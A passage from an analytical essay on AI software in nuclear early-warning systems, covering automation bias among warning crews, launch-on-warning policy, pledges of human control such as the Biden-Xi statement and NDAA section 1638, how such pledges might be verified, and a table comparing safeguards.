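| Accuracy figures and a rating from other AI models | 72 doctors using a chatbot | Diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage points higher |
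| Links to sources | 308 people answering factual questions | They relied less on wrong answers |

Giving people something to check against, or time to look before getting the AI's advice, seems to have helped, but telling them to check had no effect. The result for delayed advice is uncertain because the slower AI was also more accurate.

In a warning centre, the software could hide its classification for 30 seconds while the operator looks at the sensor tracks and records a judgement. That would take a sixth of the three minutes crews have in Blair's schedule. It could also cause missed attacks, because people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. An operator who has recorded "fire" may dismiss the software's correct answer of "missile".

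Crews can also practise with faulty output. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares people who use opaque AI to dog handlers, who are responsible for what the animal does even though they can't inspect its reasoning. He argues that lists of dos and don'ts aren't enough when mistakes can kill. He also distinguishes between capability (whether a system can do a task) and reliability (whether it does so under varied conditions). Crews can see from everyday launches that their software is capable, but they need exercises to find out how it behaves when a radar fails or a hundred missiles appear at once. Unlike a dog, software can start behaving differently overnight because of an update, and the crew would then have to practise again.

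Such exercises put false attacks on screens, which is how the alarm of November 1979 began, so they need equipment with no connection to the live system. They could also teach crews to distrust warnings in general. Bliss's students responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If half the warnings in a drill are faulty, crews may learn to dismiss half of all warnings instead of learning to recognize the faulty ones.

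### Permission to distrust the machine

Pavel Podvig suggested that the crews of 1980 could have used an option such as "I don't trust this thing" on their checklists. In Blair's account, crews report no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way. An officer could report "no confidence" because the sensors detect no attack or because the display is broken, and the leader needs to know which. A separate option for reporting unreliable output would make this clear and could also prompt the crew to warn the other posts about the suspect equipment.

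Offering the option may not be enough, because people who can ask an AI are less willing to admit that they don't know something. Operators also have a personal reason to go along with the machine, since they can blame it if its recommendation is bad. Amoroso and colleagues quote the AI risk writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observe that someone who overrides a system "will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong". Commanders would therefore have to promise not to punish an honest report of distrust, and keep that promise even when the report turned out to be wrong.

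The option also costs time if officers use it to avoid hard judgements.

### Against lack of time

A country can respond to a doubtful alarm with steps it can undo. Berghofer quotes a 1958 memorandum in which the US Air Force's chief of staff described a "Fail Safe" plan for bombers. They would take off on warning but continue to their targets only if they received a specific order, and they would turn back if communications failed. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, so the plan gives a leader more time to decide about bombers but not about missiles.

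Launching airborne command posts also helps, because a leader who knows that someone will survive to order retaliation has less reason to hurry. But the other side may see bombers and command posts taking off and mistakenly conclude that an attack is coming.

Launch notifications reduce the number of surprises. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including where each missile would take off and land. A crew that knows about a test in advance can recognise it within seconds, but the notice has to reach the crew. Norway sent its letter about the 1995 rocket five weeks before the launch, and the radar operators at Olenegorsk never saw it. An enemy could announce a test to disguise an attack, but this would hardly work for more than a few missiles.

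Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. A denial sent over it is weak evidence, because a government would deny an attack whether or not it had launched one. A message that the other side can check is more useful. For example, Moscow could have said in March 1980 that its missiles would land in Kamchatka within minutes. The hotline carries written messages that someone has to translate, so it is better suited to a crisis that lasts days than to a warning that lasts minutes.

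Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It would give militaries a forum to share information about the systems they deploy. This might prevent some misunderstandings before a crisis, but it wouldn't increase warning time.

### Should countries give up launch on warning?

Giving up launch on warning would gain the most time. The president would no longer have to decide by minute 17 and could wait for the radars to finish reporting. By minute 30, it would be clear whether any warheads had exploded. An operator's mistake or a faulty display would usually come to light before anyone launched.

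Supporters of keeping the option, such as Chambers and colleagues, argue that it deters attack, because an attacker gains less by striking first if the silo missiles may already have been launched when its warheads arrive. On this view, a policy that makes accidental war slightly more likely can still reduce the total risk of nuclear war.

How much launching silo missiles early adds to deterrence depends on which forces would survive an attack anyway. American submarines at sea are very hard to find, so an attacker would have to expect retaliation from them even if it destroyed every silo. The added deterrence is therefore probably small. It would grow if submarines became easier to find, and Horowitz describes how AI might help track them with networks of sensors in narrow passages.

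If an accidental war and a deliberate one are equally bad, launch on warning is worth keeping only if it prevents more deliberate wars than it causes accidental ones. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose it adds 1 in 1,000 to the annual chance of accidental war. It would then have to reduce the annual chance of a deliberate attack by more than 1 in 1,000, which is impossible if that chance is already 1 in 1,000 or lower.

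A president could privately decide to ride out any attack and leave the enemy unsure of the plan. Deterrence depends on what the enemy believes, so much of it would remain, while the actual plan would remove most of the danger from false alarms. But a secret decision can't reassure the other side, which may stay ready to launch early and whose own warning system can also fail.

Removing the silo missiles would also relieve the pressure, but American law makes this difficult. Congress had forbidden the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 of them in every annual defence act since fiscal year 2017. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that the 2026 act made this minimum permanent law. The minimum doesn't require a president to launch the missiles early.

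### What do promises of human control cover?

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, note that France, Britain and the United States had issued a similar declaration in 2022. The wording Biden and Xi affirmed doesn't mention the software used to determine whether a country is under attack.

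The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a US policy document, was broader. Horowitz quotes its promise to involve a person in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Warnings inform those decisions, so the promise seems to cover warning software. But it requires only that a person be involved, and a later administration can change the policy.

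The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 deals with AI and nuclear weapons in section 1638. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes its statement that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section names three safeguards:

- the functioning of the weapons
- the checks that an order really comes from the command authorities
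- the need for deliberate human action to carry out a president's decision.

All three concern what happens after a warning. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the NDAA section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning. AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", a term for a nonbinding opinion.

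Later measures could go further than section 1638. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, which could include models for missile warning, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, according to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk. This ban would be stronger than section 1638 but would still concern the launch decision. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026.

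President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 covers military AI more generally. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026) reports that the memorandum requires the Pentagon to adopt advanced systems faster while keeping them controllable. The memorandum also gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. Software that only reports missiles isn't a weapon, so such a directive may not apply to it.

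International talks have mostly dealt with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Many governments support some action (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But negotiations in November 2026 produced only a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's version of the same story (2026) adds that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia left it unclear whether the rules would be binding.

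The same month, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft resolution on governing AI. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the draft leaves out military uses. Sixty countries have endorsed a separate political declaration on responsible military use of AI, and Horowitz considers that declaration a start on shared norms.

### How could anyone verify the promises?

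Saltini and Pan see no simple way to verify a promise of human control. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a command centre uses AI. Inspectors would need access to some of a country's most secret software, and an update could make their findings obsolete the next day. Even if they saw an officer approve every warning, they wouldn't know how carefully the officer had checked.

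Governments could at least publish how their controls work. Berghofer points to France, whose defence code describes separate chains of responsibility for carrying out nuclear orders and for keeping the weapons secure. Outsiders can then check whether the procedures match what the government has promised, although they still have to trust that crews follow them.

A country could also test itself by planting errors in exercises and counting how many its crews catch. Other governments would have little reason to believe the published result, but the country's own leaders would learn whether human control worked. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards, and these tests would be one way to do that.

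### Does a person in the chain guarantee anything?

Saltini and Pan say that promises of human control create a false sense of security. A leader can make the final decision freely and still base it on a false warning. Amoroso and colleagues therefore require that people be able to judge whether the machine's output is true, weigh its advice, foresee the consequences and reject that advice. Giving an officer one display and one minute would satisfy the Biden-Xi wording on human control but not this stricter condition.

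Saltini and Pan propose a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch, for example below 1 in 10 million a year. They take the idea from civil nuclear power, where the American regulator set a limit in 1986 of one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate the risk by multiplying together each safeguard's chance of failure.

In an example with invented numbers, false threat data appears once a year. Automatic checks miss it 1 time in 100, the operator misses 1 in 20 of the errors that pass the checks, and the leader launches on 1 in 100 of the errors the operator misses. The risk of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 200,000 a year, fifty times the limit of 1 in 10 million. The operator reduces the risk twentyfold, but she would have to miss only 1 error in 1,000 to meet the limit. If she trusts the automatic checks and misses half of the errors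 that pass them, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000 a year.

The calculation shows how much the operator contributes, but the inputs are hard to find. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational factors poorly, and that countries may find they can't calculate the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise alone guarantees. The limit is also extremely strict. Barrett and colleagues' model, which didn't include AI, gave a median estimate of 0.9% a year for accidental war, 90,000 times the limit.

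The European Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts, proposed halting the riskiest uses of AI until governments agree on a framework for assessing risk. For less risky models, it favoured government talks on keeping humans in control. The proposal avoids relying on a number that nobody can calculate, but governments would have to agree on which uses are the riskiest.

Horowitz argues that there is less reason to worry because militaries test their systems strictly and want them to work, and because leaders dislike losing control over decisions about escalation. He expects countries to avoid dangerous uses of AI if they are confident that they can retaliate. He also takes the Biden-Xi statement as evidence that rivals share an interest in preventing accidental war.

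The promise excludes a machine that launches by itself, which would be worse than a careless officer, but it may not exclude much else. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. People would arguably still have controlled the launch, but only after a machine had classified the situation as a nuclear attack.

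Horowitz's argument about incentives is strongest for the launch decision, because leaders want to keep that decision for themselves. It is weaker for warning software, because a leader gives up nothing obvious by accepting a faster and usually more accurate report. So the critics are right that the existing promises leave out warning systems, where most of the known errors began. An operator can correct those errors only if she has access to evidence the software hasn't processed and enough time to examine it.

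| Safeguard | Inaccurate output | Misunderstanding | Lack of time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message checks and a separate test centre | Helps | Little effect | Little effect | Fewer serious alarms after June 1980, perhaps for other reasons |
| Independent sensors | Helps | Helps, if operators can see the readings | Worsens | Officers used them to reject the alarms of 1979 and 1980 |
| Fail-safe reviews | May help | May help | May help | Findings are secret |
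| Source and age of data on the display | Little effect | Helps | Worsens slightly | Mixed results in experiments |
| Practice with faulty output | No effect | Helps, but can cause distrust | May help | A third fewer wrong instructions followed in one experiment |
| Option to report distrust | No effect | Helps | Worsens if overused | No direct test; people decline to answer less often when they have AI |
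| Judging before seeing the advice | No effect | Helps, but can make people reject good advice | Worsens | One small experiment with delayed advice |
| Reversible protective steps | No effect | Can mislead the other side | Helps | Crews shut down their engines safely in June 1980 |
| Hotlines and launch notifications | Little effect | Helps, if the message arrives | Helps | Norway's notice never reached the radar crew |
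| Giving up launch on warning | Errors have time to come to light | Errors have time to come to light | Helps most | Follows from flight times; the effect on deterrence is disputed |
| Promise of human control over launch | No effect | Little effect | No effect | Nobody can easily verify it |
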